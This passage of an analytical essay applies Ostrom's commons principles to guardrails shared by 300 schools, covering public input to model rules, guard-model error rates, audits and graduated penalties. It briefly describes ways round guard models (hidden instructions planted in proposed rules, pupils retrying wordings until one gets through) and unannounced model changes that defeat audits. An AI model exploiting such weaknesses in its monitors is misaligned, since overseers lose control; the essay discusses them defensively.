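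The satisfaction scores are better evidence for quotas and vetoes. They rose under the curated regime and again with the veto. Under curation, they also became more equal across the six groups, with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, falling from 0.096 to 0.043. But Mushkani describes the survey method as lightweight. The veto's benefit is plausible but uncertain, because the extra 0.56 points are about as large as the variation within each regime (0.44 and 0.66).

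The repair times are even weaker evidence because they come from a synthetic log of 50 incidents per regime, not from community groups fixing harmful answers. The study also used only one model and a small set of questions about Montréal. It shows that people can write prompts together and run them under different rules, but not that a veto makes repairs five times faster.

The veto would need to change before schools could use it for guardrails. Suspending a bad prompt removes its influence on the model, which is usually what the objectors want, but suspending a guardrail removes protection. If one group of schools objects to the wording of the self-harm rule, the software should return to the previous version during the review instead of switching the rule off.

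Participation was uneven even though the project recruited widely. The word "wheelchair" appeared in 7.6 per cent of the expanded set of prompts, while references to LGBTQ+ and Indigenous people appeared in 0.7 to 1.4 per cent. Mushkani recommends targeted recruitment, rotating seats for maintainers and published data on who takes part, to prevent vocal groups from taking over.

In Mushkani's design, contributors vote on quotas and on the checklist for new prompts, but the city treats the whole collection as "advisory". To give contributors leverage, Mushkani suggests "prompt strikes", in which they temporarily withdraw their prompts to protest against misuse. Schools should not do this with safety rules, because pupils would bear the consequences. They could instead put pressure on the developer by no longer sending it free error reports, which would leave every protection in place.

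### Facebook's three votes

Facebook went further than this between 2009 and 2012, when it promised to let users make binding decisions about its site rules. It held three votes, each binding only if more than 30 per cent of active users took part.

| Vote | Votes cast | Approximate number of users | Turnout | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | over 600,000 | 200 million | 0.3% | 60 million |
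| June 2012 | 342,632 | 900 million | 0.04% | 270 million |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | over 1 billion | under 0.1% | over 300 million |

In Facebook's first vote, about 75 per cent of voters preferred the new rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Facebook waived its 30 per cent turnout threshold and adopted the rules. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported that the company's general counsel said it would consider lowering the threshold. It was still 30 per cent in 2012. In June that year, Facebook did not follow the voters' choice, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012).

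Facebook's last user vote was on a set of changes that included ending such votes. Schrage (2012), writing for Facebook in *Our Site Governance Vote*, reported that 589,141 people, or 88 per cent of voters, wanted to keep the old rules, but Facebook adopted the new ones. Schrage pointed to the low turnout, despite emails and notices in users' news feeds, and said that users' comments had already led to some clarifications. Users could still comment on later changes but could no longer vote on them.

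So Facebook's users could decide in principle, but their votes only ever served as advice, which the company followed when they supported the change it had proposed. Some researchers had already called the first vote "democracy theatre", according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, objected in 2012 that the threshold and the one-week voting period were hard to meet.

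The low turnout was predictable, because a user who read two long legal documents and voted had almost no chance of changing the result. The threshold also favoured Facebook, which could adopt its own proposal whenever most people ignored the vote. If the old rules had stayed in force unless enough users approved new ones, the company would have had a stronger reason to get people to vote.

A turnout threshold is also a poor way to find out what users want. A random sample of 1,000 users would usually match the opinion of all users to within about three percentage points. The 668,872 people who chose to vote may have been far less representative. Facebook could have let a randomly chosen panel make a binding decision and paid its members to study the documents.

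A 30 per cent threshold would be easier for the 300 schools to meet than it was for Facebook, because only 90 schools would have to vote and each could make one member of staff responsible for voting. Facebook's experience is therefore a strong argument against mass votes by individual users, but a much weaker one against votes among organisations.

### Public advice on how models behave

AI developers have mostly asked small groups of people for their views. In 2023 Anthropic tested this approach in Collective Constitutional AI, a project that built on its method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), members of the public proposed and voted on principles, and the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the public model's performance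 as equal or superior and identifies a path to more democratic training. The public decided the content of the experimental model's principles but had no vote on the rules for Anthropic's products.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten teams across twelve countries to try similar methods. The teams ran into shifting public opinion, biased selection of participants and difficulty combining views on polarising subjects. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that developers have explored such methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

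OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment project came closer to a product that people use. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the choice. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time.

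The figure of 80 per cent needs careful interpretation as a measure of public support for the Spec. If it means how often a person and the model put two answers in the same order, random guessing would reach 50 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, so it may have agreed with the participants partly because it had learned what people like. The participants never reviewed the Spec itself, and OpenAI chose the prompts.

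OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether it improved the match with people's rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as how participants wanted the model to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent. But relying on a researcher to read the responses would not work well with many more participants.

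The public could only advise, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt, postpone or reject. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), the rejected proposals included customised political content and erotica, because of the risks. OpenAI argued that participants had judged individual answers and could not see wider dangers, such as large-scale political manipulation. This is a fair reason not to turn their rankings directly into rules, though OpenAI could have explained the dangers to them and asked again. It did not check its final proposals with them. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt public proposals about rules higher in its hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the fixed rules.

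The more recent examples have not given the public a binding vote either. Newsroom America reported that OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the Spec added support for human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI still writes the Spec itself. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, from May 2026, described dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic consulted these participants, who could influence its thinking but had no binding vote.

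Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* credits many people inside and outside the company, and several Claude models, as contributors. But Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it does not specify who is in charge of changes or who must approve them. He thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend. That is reasonable for a second draft, but a company could name the people who approve amendments without making amendments difficult. The law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects more fundamentally that Anthropic has put itself at the top. It also warns that such a thorough document may make open questions look settled when the public should still be debating them.

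*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the whole industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended looser guardrails by arguing that the world should accept some harm in return for the technology's benefits. Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a joint body to coordinate safety tests, but the three companies fund it, and Austin considers it no more democratic than the current arrangement.

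*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests asking who takes part at which stage, which decisions are open to them, and how their input affects the outcome. OpenAI's project did fairly well on who took part, since it reached people in many countries, but worst on how their input affected the outcome. As a modest improvement, a developer could choose a few defaults with no serious safety risk, ask a representative panel to decide them, and promise in advance to adopt its decision for a year.

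### Do the schools need to share values?

Even a binding vote may fail if the voters have little in common. Ostrom's eight principles don't explain how a community comes to share values or keeps them, so they may presuppose shared values. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory that a lasting society has to secure resources, pursue common goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divides these four tasks among sixteen kinds of institution, including some that teach and preserve values, as a checklist for large societies of AI agents. Ruan chose this scheme over Ostrom's framework, which in Ruan's view concentrates on individual configurations of rules and lacks systematic coverage.

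The division into sixteen deserves little weight, since a different theory would divide society differently. Ruan presents the scheme as an interpretive aid, not as a testable claim. But the worry about shared values is serious. Children in a village such as Törbel grew up among people who already followed the grazing rules. The 300 schools might include Catholic, Muslim and secular ones in several countries, and their staff may never meet.

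The best reply is that customisation reduces how much they have to agree on. Unlike households that share a pasture, a Catholic school and a secular one can follow different rules on religion. They need to agree only on rules that affect other groups and on how to make joint decisions. OpenAI's survey gives this reply some support. Participants largely agreed with the Spec on honesty, fairness and admitting uncertainty, and the differences were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. Separate settings could accommodate many of these differences, within the developer's fixed rules for children.

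The schools also do not need permanent values. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recommends periodically asking affected people what they prefer, for example through a vote, because laws and attitudes change along with the technology. It describes an experiment by Koster and colleagues in which AI agents learned from people's behaviour and preferences, proposed new rules, and had people vote on the outcomes. Schools could similarly use AI to draft compromises. A yearly vote would show whether members still supported a rule, but it would not make them trust each other.

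The reply does not work when members disagree about what counts as a spillover. Suppose a pupil at a secular school has the tutor write a comic sketch about a prophet, and it circulates among pupils at a religious school. The religious school wants a joint rule because it believes the sketch harms its pupils, while the secular school regards the sketch as ordinary free expression and wants to keep its own setting. Separate settings cannot resolve this dispute, because the schools disagree about whether separate settings are appropriate.

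The schools could agree in advance on a short list of spillovers that justify a joint rule, such as threats, private information and humiliating stories about real pupils, and require a two-thirds vote to add to it. The sketch would then stay a matter for each school unless most of the others also saw it as harmful. A school that could not accept this might join a different rule set, but fewer schools would then share the upkeep of each set.

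## Who checks that the rules are followed

Somebody has to check that people follow the rules, even when the schools adopt them by a binding vote. Ostrom's fourth principle calls for monitors who are users or answer to the users, and the review of 77 cases found strong support for it.

### The next farmer in line

Farmers in Valencia take water from the canal in a fixed order. When the water reaches a farmer, he opens his gate and takes all he needs, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he misses his turn and waits for the next round, so he works near the canal as his turn approaches. There he can easily watch the farmer ahead of him, who would notice if he opened his gate early. Ostrom explains that monitoring takes little extra effort in such systems because it is a by-product of waiting for water.

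The farmers also pay ditch-riders, who patrol the canals. An official called the syndic supervises the ditch-riders and can lose his job if the water is not shared fairly. In nearby Murcia and Orihuela, the farmers of each canal section nominate their own guard, who usually comes from that section.

Books of fines survive from Castellón, which had a similar system. They record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally, so the roughly 200 recorded thefts amount to 0.8 per cent of 25,000 chances. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even if they missed three out of four, the rate would have been only 3.2 per cent.

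Watching also reassures a farmer that his neighbours are obeying the rules. When the temptation to break the rules grows, people may need to watch more closely. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, even the guards were tempted to break the dikes for water, so all the adult men patrolled together every night.

### Users, resource and monitors

Monitoring a commons involves three tasks, each of which has a counterpart for guardrails.

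| What people watch | Spanish irrigation | A shared rule set |
|---|---|---|
| The users | Does anyone take water out of turn? | Does a message, or a school's private setting, break a rule? |
| The resource | How much water is in the reservoir? | How many harmless replies do the rules block, and how long is the reviewers' queue? |
| The monitors | Do the ditch-riders treat everyone fairly? | Does the guard model apply the rules as the schools wrote them? |

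In a large forest, it is hard to watch the users because a few guards have to cover a lot of ground. With guardrails this is easy, because software can check every message. It is much harder to check the monitor, because the developer usually runs the guard model, chooses its version and keeps its logs. The schools cannot read one another's conversations to see how well the guard model works, and they shouldn't be able to, for the sake of the pupils' privacy.

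Users still notice some errors. A teacher will complain when the guardrail blocks her lesson, like a farmer whose water has not arrived. But if the tutor writes a pupil's graded essay, the pupil is pleased and nobody else sees the conversation. Complaints will therefore reveal false refusals much better than missed violations.

### 219 flags, of which 19 are right

Suppose one school's pupils send 10,000 messages in a month, and 20 of them break a rule. The guard model catches 95 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other messages:

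- correct flags: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- false flags: 0.02 × 9,980 ≈ 200

Only 19 of the 219 flags, or about 9 per cent, are correct. There are 499 harmless messages for every violation, so even a low error rate produces many false flags.

A teacher at each school could review the flags, which would take over seven hours a month at two minutes per flag. Across all 300 schools, this would take about 2,190 hours a month, or nearly 15 full-time jobs, whereas reviewing the schools' proposals for new rules took one full-time job.

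If nobody reviews the flags and the software blocks every flagged message, about 200 harmless questions go unanswered at each school every month. This hurts pupils and teachers, but the developer has more to fear from the one violation the guard model missed. If the developer alone sets the strictness, it will therefore probably make the guardrail stricter than the schools would like.

Reducing false flags would help reviewers far more than catching the last violation. If the guard model caught all 20 violations, the share of correct flags would rise only from 8.7 to 9.1 per cent. If it wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of harmless messages instead of 2 per cent, the share would rise to 49 per cent. The schools could also have a second guard model recheck the 219 flags. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first model's, about 22 flags would remain, 18 of them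 correct. But two models will often misclassify the same messages, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

Tests on real posts suggest that the 2 per cent is realistic and the 95 per cent optimistic. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) judged 2.7 per cent of 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky to be unsafe under the site's rules. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.5, found 67 per cent of the unsafe posts, and 45 per cent of its flags were wrong. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.5 per cent of the harmless posts. At these rates, in a school with 20 violations in 10,000 messages, only about 8 per cent of its flags would be right. This is a rough estimate, because the sample contained only 27 unsafe posts and social media differs from tutoring.

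Bluesky's own moderation system raised no false alarms in this sample but caught only 12 per cent of the unsafe posts. Majumdar and colleagues also found that models flagged roughly half as many posts when given detailed rules with exceptions rather than short descriptions of each kind of harm. Schools could therefore reduce false flags by writing down what a rule does not cover.

### What a written rule leaves open

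"Policy-as-prompt" means giving a language model a written rule and asking the model to apply it. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, a short workshop paper on moderating online communities, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that this cannot fully govern what the model does. They base their argument on earlier research, and the paper contains no experiment.

A school that writes the rule "never discuss religion" cannot be sure that the model will follow it. Models do not follow instructions reliably, and people can trick them with messages that contain instructions of their own. A community's rule also ranks below the instructions of the model's developer.

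Neumann and colleagues also worry about how this affects communities that govern themselves. Volunteers who apply the rules learn where those rules fail, and the community can then revise them. If an AI model takes over this work, the volunteers may lose that knowledge. They may begin to write rules that suit the model instead of the members, or keep the exact wording secret so that nobody can get round it. The community's norms would then depend partly on which model it used.

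This is plausible, and it fits Ostrom's account of farmers who learned by watching, but nobody has tested it here. Neumann and colleagues' remedy is for AI only to assist human decisions, which is also difficult to apply to guardrails because the 300 schools send 3 million messages a month. People could hear appeals and check a sample, but they couldn't approve every reply before a pupil reads it.

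### The same rule, a different verdict

Experiments support the claim that a written rule does not fully control the verdict. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) gave guard models conversations that broke a rule, then deleted the rule and asked again, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard, despite being trained on thousands of written policies, switched to "safe" in only 36 per cent of cases. The small general model Qwen3-4B switched in 64 per cent, and a version that reasons before answering did so in 82 per cent. If the schools repealed their rule on religion, a guard model with this weakness might keep blocking the history lesson.

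Changing the order of the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7 to 74.2 per cent, but it made almost no difference to the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. Li and colleagues were introducing a rival guard model, so they had an interest in finding faults in DynaGuard. However, the deletion test is simple enough that the schools could repeat it themselves.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning, and three people confirmed that each version was equivalent. Across four small, inexpensive models, rewording changed up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts, beyond the changes seen when a model judges the same case twice. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32 to 71 per cent of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction.

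Real changes affected the models' responses much more than rewording did, according to Weng and colleagues' own figures, although they describe the two effects as comparable in strength. They also deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so rewording would probably have less effect in ordinary use. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no additional changes after rewording, which suggests that better models may largely solve this problem.

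In the Bluesky study, too, 95 to 96 per cent of a model's verdicts stayed the same whether it received more or less detail about the rules. But when a model flags few posts, a small change in its verdicts can greatly change how many it flags. A model that goes from flagging 8 per cent of posts to 4 per cent can keep 96 per cent of its verdicts and still halve the number of people it blocks.

A new model version can have a larger effect than new wording. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had older and newer models review the same research papers under the same instructions. The share of papers they rated as worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points between two versions of Claude Opus and by 53 between two versions of Gemini. Telling the Opus models that about 30 per cent of papers get accepted did not close the gap. The two Opus versions still ranked the papers in a fairly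 similar order (correlation 0.73), so the newer one had mainly become stricter. A rule against giving out phone numbers leaves less room for such shifts than a judgement of quality, but a rule that the tutor's language must be "suitable for children" could be just as vulnerable.

The schools might not know that the model had changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports running the same test on one dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. The effect under study appeared in all eight runs in May and in none of the eight in June. The researchers infer that OpenAI updated the model without announcing it, though this is a single case and they could not see inside the company. According to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a provider can replace the model behind a name, or keep the model and deliver it differently. After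 either change, an earlier audit may no longer describe what customers are using, and nothing in the audit would show this.

A guard model's explanations are not a reliable check either. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight models on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups use among themselves to express pride or friendship. People from those groups had judged which posts used the slurs this way. The models' agreement with them ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

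When Chance and Chang added definitions to the instructions, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions. The explanations used words from the definitions whichever decision the model had made. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old, and newer ones may judge better. Still, the schools should not assume that a guard model has followed their rule just because its explanation quotes it. The low agreement also illustrates why Ostrom's farmers wanted guards from their own section of the canal who knew the people and the place.

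### Checking a rule before everyone uses it

The schools also have to check proposed rules before they take effect. This is much easier than checking conversations, because people can read all 300 proposals that come in each month.

Most bad proposals will be honest mistakes, but some could be deliberately harmful. An exception in one rule might weaken another rule's protection. A definition might be so broad that it silences a particular group of pupils. Because a guard model reads its rules as ordinary text, a proposal could contain hidden instructions to the model. A rule's examples might include a real pupil's private information.

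Software could run several tests on each proposal, using a separate copy of the tutor that no pupil can reach:

- Remove the new rule and see whether the messages it is supposed to block now get through. If the guard model still blocks them, the rule isn't what is stopping them.
- Reword the rule, and move it up and down the list. The verdicts should stay the same.
- Run the test messages for the existing 60 rules with the new rule in place, to find any verdicts that change unexpectedly.

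A person from another school should then read the rule itself, since a rule that discriminates against some pupils could pass all these tests. The school that proposes a rule should not choose its reviewer. Drawing reviewers by lot would make it harder for two schools to approve each other's proposals as a favour.

### Substitutes for neighbours' eyes

Several kinds of evidence could replace some of what the farmers learned by standing next to the canal. The irrigation community in Alicante already used one, a notice posted outside the tavern that listed the reservoir's level, the name of everyone who had received water in the last rotation, and how much each person got.

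With a **change log**, the schools could see who changed which rule, when and why. Software can record this with almost no effort. OpenAI already publishes successive versions of its Model Spec, but it decides what to publish. A log of the rules also does not show changes to the model that applies them. The schools' log should therefore include the guard model's version, and their contract should require the developer to announce every update.

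A shared test set can reveal unannounced changes. If an update raised each rule's rate of false refusals from 1 to 2 per cent, a single rule tested on 100 harmless messages would show about two errors instead of one, which could easily be chance. Pooling the tests for all 60 rules would give 6,000 messages and about 120 errors instead of 60, which would almost certainly reflect a real change.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a public system of this kind. Every two weeks it asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat encyclopedia text about 421 social issues, and recorded what they refused. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began to refuse much more text about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 started refusing text about abortion pills. Neither change had been announced. Outsiders can run the test without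 the company's permission, although it cannot show why a model changed. AI Watchman is accountable to its researchers, but the schools could run a test set that is accountable to the schools themselves. They would need to keep some of the messages secret so that the developer could not train its model on them.

Published error rates are useful only if people know what they measure. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that would list how stable a model's verdicts are when someone rewords the rules, along with the model version and test date, so the schools could see when a result was out of date. Developers already publish some error rates, but they usually choose the test, so the schools should ask for results on their own messages.

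**Outside auditors** can examine internal records that users cannot see. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits. OpenAI also supports a proposal to make outside safety reviews compulsory (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

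An auditor hired by a developer may not be free to tell users what it finds. In October 2026 Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* summarised a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to control what independent auditors published. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI said that its cuts protected confidential information. Protecting trade secrets is reasonable, but a company that can also remove embarrassing findings has too much control over its auditors. Auditing is also technically difficult because, as Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

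European law gives auditors a duty to someone other than the company. In August 2026 the EU placed ChatGPT under the strictest requirements of its Digital Services Act, a law on online services, and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). These requirements include independent audits, public reports and data access for outside researchers, under the Commission's supervision. But the decision is based on ChatGPT's search function, and it is unclear how far it extends to ordinary chat (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The law is also aimed at risks to society as a whole, so an auditor might never look at the schools' rule on drugs.

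**Privacy-preserving statistics** would let the schools share counts instead of conversations. A small school's exact count could expose an individual pupil, so the software could add a random number, positive or negative, to each school's published count. Suppose each school has 20 violations and the random numbers have a standard deviation of 10. Each school's published count would be unreliable, but the random numbers would mostly cancel out across all 300 schools. The total of 6,000 would typically be off by about 173 (10 × √300), or less than 3 per cent.

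These totals could reassure the schools that most pupils follow the rules, just as Valencia's farmers could see for themselves that most other farmers did. The mathematics is well established, but no shared set of guardrails appears to use it yet. The developer would probably do the counting, so the schools would have to trust the developer or have somebody check the software. The figures would also depend on the guard model's accuracy. If the software counted flags that nobody had reviewed, it would report about 219 violations per school instead of 20.

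### A guard the schools can dismiss

Valencia's farmers pay their guards, who can lose their jobs for neglecting their work. The schools could come closest to this by downloading a guard model such as gpt-oss-safeguard and hiring a small team to run it. Nobody could then update the model without the schools' knowledge, and they could test a replacement on their own messages before switching. They could also decide for themselves how many false refusals to accept to catch one more violation.

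This would cost money, and the team would have access to messages from pupils at all 300 schools. The schools would therefore need to limit what the team could read and have somebody else check its work. The schools would have no control over the developer's checks for the fixed rules. If those checks blocked a harmless biology question, the schools could document the error and complain, but only the developer could correct it.

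## Penalties for breaking rules, and ways to settle disputes

Young men on horseback used to patrol the shared mountain land of Hirano, a Japanese village near Mount Fuji. Parts of that land stayed closed until the headman announced the harvest. If the patrol caught someone cutting grass there before then, it took his tools, his horse and the grass. He could get the tools and the horse back by apologising and handing over a bottle or two of sake, but the village kept the grass.

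If the offence was more serious or the apology unconvincing, the head of the offender's household or his temple priest had to apologise for him and pay a larger fine. The village could then ostracise him, first by ending social contact and later by refusing to trade with him. An ostracised household could lose its irrigation water and access to the shared land. The last step was banishment. McKean reports in *Making the Commons Work* that villages very rarely had to go beyond apologies and fines.

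In the three villages McKean studied, only one offence against the commons led to ostracism. A former headman had cut fresh grass on a compulsory holiday, which did the land no harm. But he claimed that the rules did not apply to a man of his rank, refused to apologise and rejected his relatives' attempts to mediate. In the end he had to shop in distant towns, and his neighbours would not help him put out a fire.

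Hirano's penalties are a clear example of graduated sanctions, Ostrom's fifth principle.

### Why the first penalty can be small

A bottle of sake was too small a penalty to deter anyone, but the offender also lost the grass he had taken, so he gained nothing by breaking the rule. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, adds that being caught could make him more confident that most of his neighbours were obeying the rules, because a patrol that noticed him would probably notice them too.

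A small penalty also allows for mistakes and bad luck. Someone who normally follows the rules may break one in a crisis, and the neighbour who catches him may need the same leniency next year. Ostrom thought a large fine in such a case could cause resentment and make the offender less willing to obey in future. With a small penalty, everyone else still hears about the incident and knows that somebody is enforcing the rules.

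Penalties have to rise for repeat offenders, who are more dangerous because others may stop obeying if they see someone getting away with it. McKean writes that villagers knew they might be forgiven once if they broke a rule out of desperation, but would suffer if they did it out of malice.

Villagers sometimes waived even the small penalty. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in nearby Yamanaka took wood illegally, and witnesses kept quiet because they expected the hardship to pass. The thieves also limited how much they took, and the commons survived. Yamanaka could tolerate the theft partly because its people also had access to a much larger slope shared with other villages.

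The Japanese patrols drank the sake they took from rule-breakers, and guards in the Spanish irrigation systems kept part of the fines. This rewarded them for watching, but it may also have tempted them to fine people too readily. In a computer simulation by Zosh et al., very harsh penalties emerged when policy makers could redistribute the fines. A simulation is weak evidence about real guards, but this result is still a reason not to pay the schools' reviewers out of fines.

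### How common graduated penalties were

In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) found fewer graduated penalties than Ostrom's principle would suggest. They coded several centuries of written rules from ten Dutch, seven Spanish and seven English commons. The Dutch and Spanish commoners attached a penalty to fewer than half of their rules, compared with 79 per cent in England. The share of graduated penalties was only 7 per cent in the Dutch commons, 1 per cent in the Spanish and zero in the English.

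Dutch commoners mostly used graduated penalties against immediate threats to crops and livestock. In Coevorden in 1617, anyone who put an unbranded animal on the common paid one daalder. If he had still not branded it eight days after another warning, he paid a second daalder, and after a third warning he lost the animal.

De Moor and colleagues suggest that people who made their own rules understood them better and needed fewer penalties. In England, manorial courts made the rules and imposed penalties, and commoners had less control. This explanation is plausible, but the three countries differed in many other ways.

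The low percentages also depend on how "graduated" is defined. Ostrom's principle covers penalties that vary with the context of an offence. De Moor and colleagues put penalties that varied with circumstances, such as whether the offence happened by day or night, into a separate category, along with those that depended on the offender's status. This category made up 27 per cent in Spain, and Ostrom would probably have counted some of it as graduated. Written rules don't record how often a guard let someone off lightly. Even so, these commons lasted for generations, so a written scale of rising fines was evidently not essential.

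### Two experiments

Laboratory experiments, unlike historical records, can show what would have happened under different penalties. In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) compared strict penalties with graduated ones, which depended on how often the offender had broken the rules before. Participants played a game in which they shared a resource and could punish one another. The experimenters imposed the type of penalty in some groups and let the players choose it in others.

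Graduated penalties were more effective in the long term. The results only partly supported the idea that penalties work better when the players choose them, so the schools should not assume that a vote will make a badly designed penalty effective.

In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2024) studied how groups learn to use penalties. They put 288 American students into 72 groups of four, who harvested tokens worth 2 cents each from a shared screen. The tokens multiplied if players left some alone. With good timing, a group could collect about 548 tokens in a four-minute round, while a group that took everything at once got about 232. When penalties were available, a player could spend one token to take two from another player.

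Some groups could talk and use penalties from the first round. Others could do neither for the first three rounds. The rest could punish but not talk during those rounds, which the researchers expected to produce arbitrary punishment. Once a group could talk, it could also use penalties, and the researchers advised half of the groups to discuss whether, how and why to use them, to let both the punisher and the punished explain themselves, and to settle disagreements politely.

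| First three rounds | Tokens per round without guidance | Tokens per round with guidance | Groups that agreed to use penalties without guidance | Groups that agreed to use penalties with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking and penalties | 346 | 374 | 2 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Neither | 362 | 395 | 2 of 11 | 7 of 14 |
| Penalties without talking | 352 | 421 | 1 of 13 | 7 of 12 |

(The token figures are medians for the rounds in which groups could talk.)

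Guidance helped groups however they had begun, and it helped most in those that had started by punishing one another without explanation. With guidance, these groups collected about 20 per cent more than similar groups without it. Many then agreed to punish offenders jointly, which cost each player less and made revenge harder. Without guidance, nearly half of the groups that began this way could not reach any agreement about penalties.

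DeCaro and colleagues assigned the guidance at random, so it probably caused the larger harvests. The effect of the penalties is less certain, because each group chose whether to use them. The guidance also told people to discuss penalties, so it is unsurprising that more of the groups given guidance adopted them.

Each penalty took the same two tokens from the offender, so the experiment did not test graduated penalties. I think it is better evidence for Ostrom's sixth principle, on resolving disputes, because the successful groups were the ones advised to hear both sides. The participants were students playing for a few dollars, but the 300 schools could easily copy the advice.

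### When the guardrail has already blocked the request

Suppose a pupil asks the tutor to write her graded essay and the guardrail blocks the reply. In Hirano, the patrol had to catch the offender and take back the grass. The pupil received nothing to take back, so there is little reason to punish her. She may not have broken a rule at all, since guard models make mistakes.

A short message explaining the rule can still inform her, as the sake fine did. It does not reassure other pupils, because they never see it. The schools would need to publish totals to reassure them.

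Penalties are still useful against three kinds of behaviour that blocking does not stop.

Suppose each new wording has a 1 per cent chance of getting a forbidden answer, and the attempts are independent. A pupil who tries 100 wordings has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one such answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the software pauses the conversation after five attempts and a teacher then steps in, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. However, the schools should not punish a pupil who finds a gap and reports it, or pupils will stop reporting them.

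A school might loosen its rule on medical questions for a nursing course and then let every pupil use the looser version. The guardrail cannot catch this, because the school's own setting allows it. In the earlier model of shared tolerance, a school that loosened a rule gained 5 and expected to lose 1, because the chance of an incident was only 1 in 1,000. A penalty imposed only after an incident would have to exceed 4,000 to cancel the remaining gain of 4. If the group instead checked settings and had a 50 per cent chance of noticing the misuse, a penalty of just over 8 would be enough. Small penalties can therefore deter misuse that people notice early, but they cannot deter anyone from risking a rare disaster.

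**Harmful contributions.** A school might propose a rule with hidden instructions to the guard model, or send so many careless proposals that reviewers cannot keep up. The schools are in much the same position as Hirano, because these proposals take reviewers' time even if nobody adopts them.

### Warning, restriction, suspension, ban

The schools could use four steps, with different versions for pupils and for schools.

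| Step | For a pupil | For a school |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A message explains the rule | The other schools explain the problem and ask for a correction |
| Narrower permissions | A pause after several blocked attempts | The school can no longer loosen the rule it misused |
| Suspension | No access to the tutor for a week, except in lessons | No proposals or votes for a term |
| Ban | No access to the tutor | Removal from the group |

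Software can issue the first warning, but people should decide on anything more serious, and only breaches that a person has confirmed should count towards a suspension. Suppose instead that three flags led to a suspension and nobody checked them. In the earlier figures, an average pupil sends 20 messages a month and the guard model wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. Over a ten-month school year, a pupil who did nothing wrong would receive four false flags on average. If the errors were independent, about 76 per cent of such pupils would be suspended.

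A pupil's own school is best placed to deal with her if she breaks a rule, because it knows whether she was cheating, joking or in distress. The other schools, or a committee they elect, could deal with a school that broke the group's rules. The developer would decide on breaches of its fixed rules, and it can suspend a school even if the other schools disagree.

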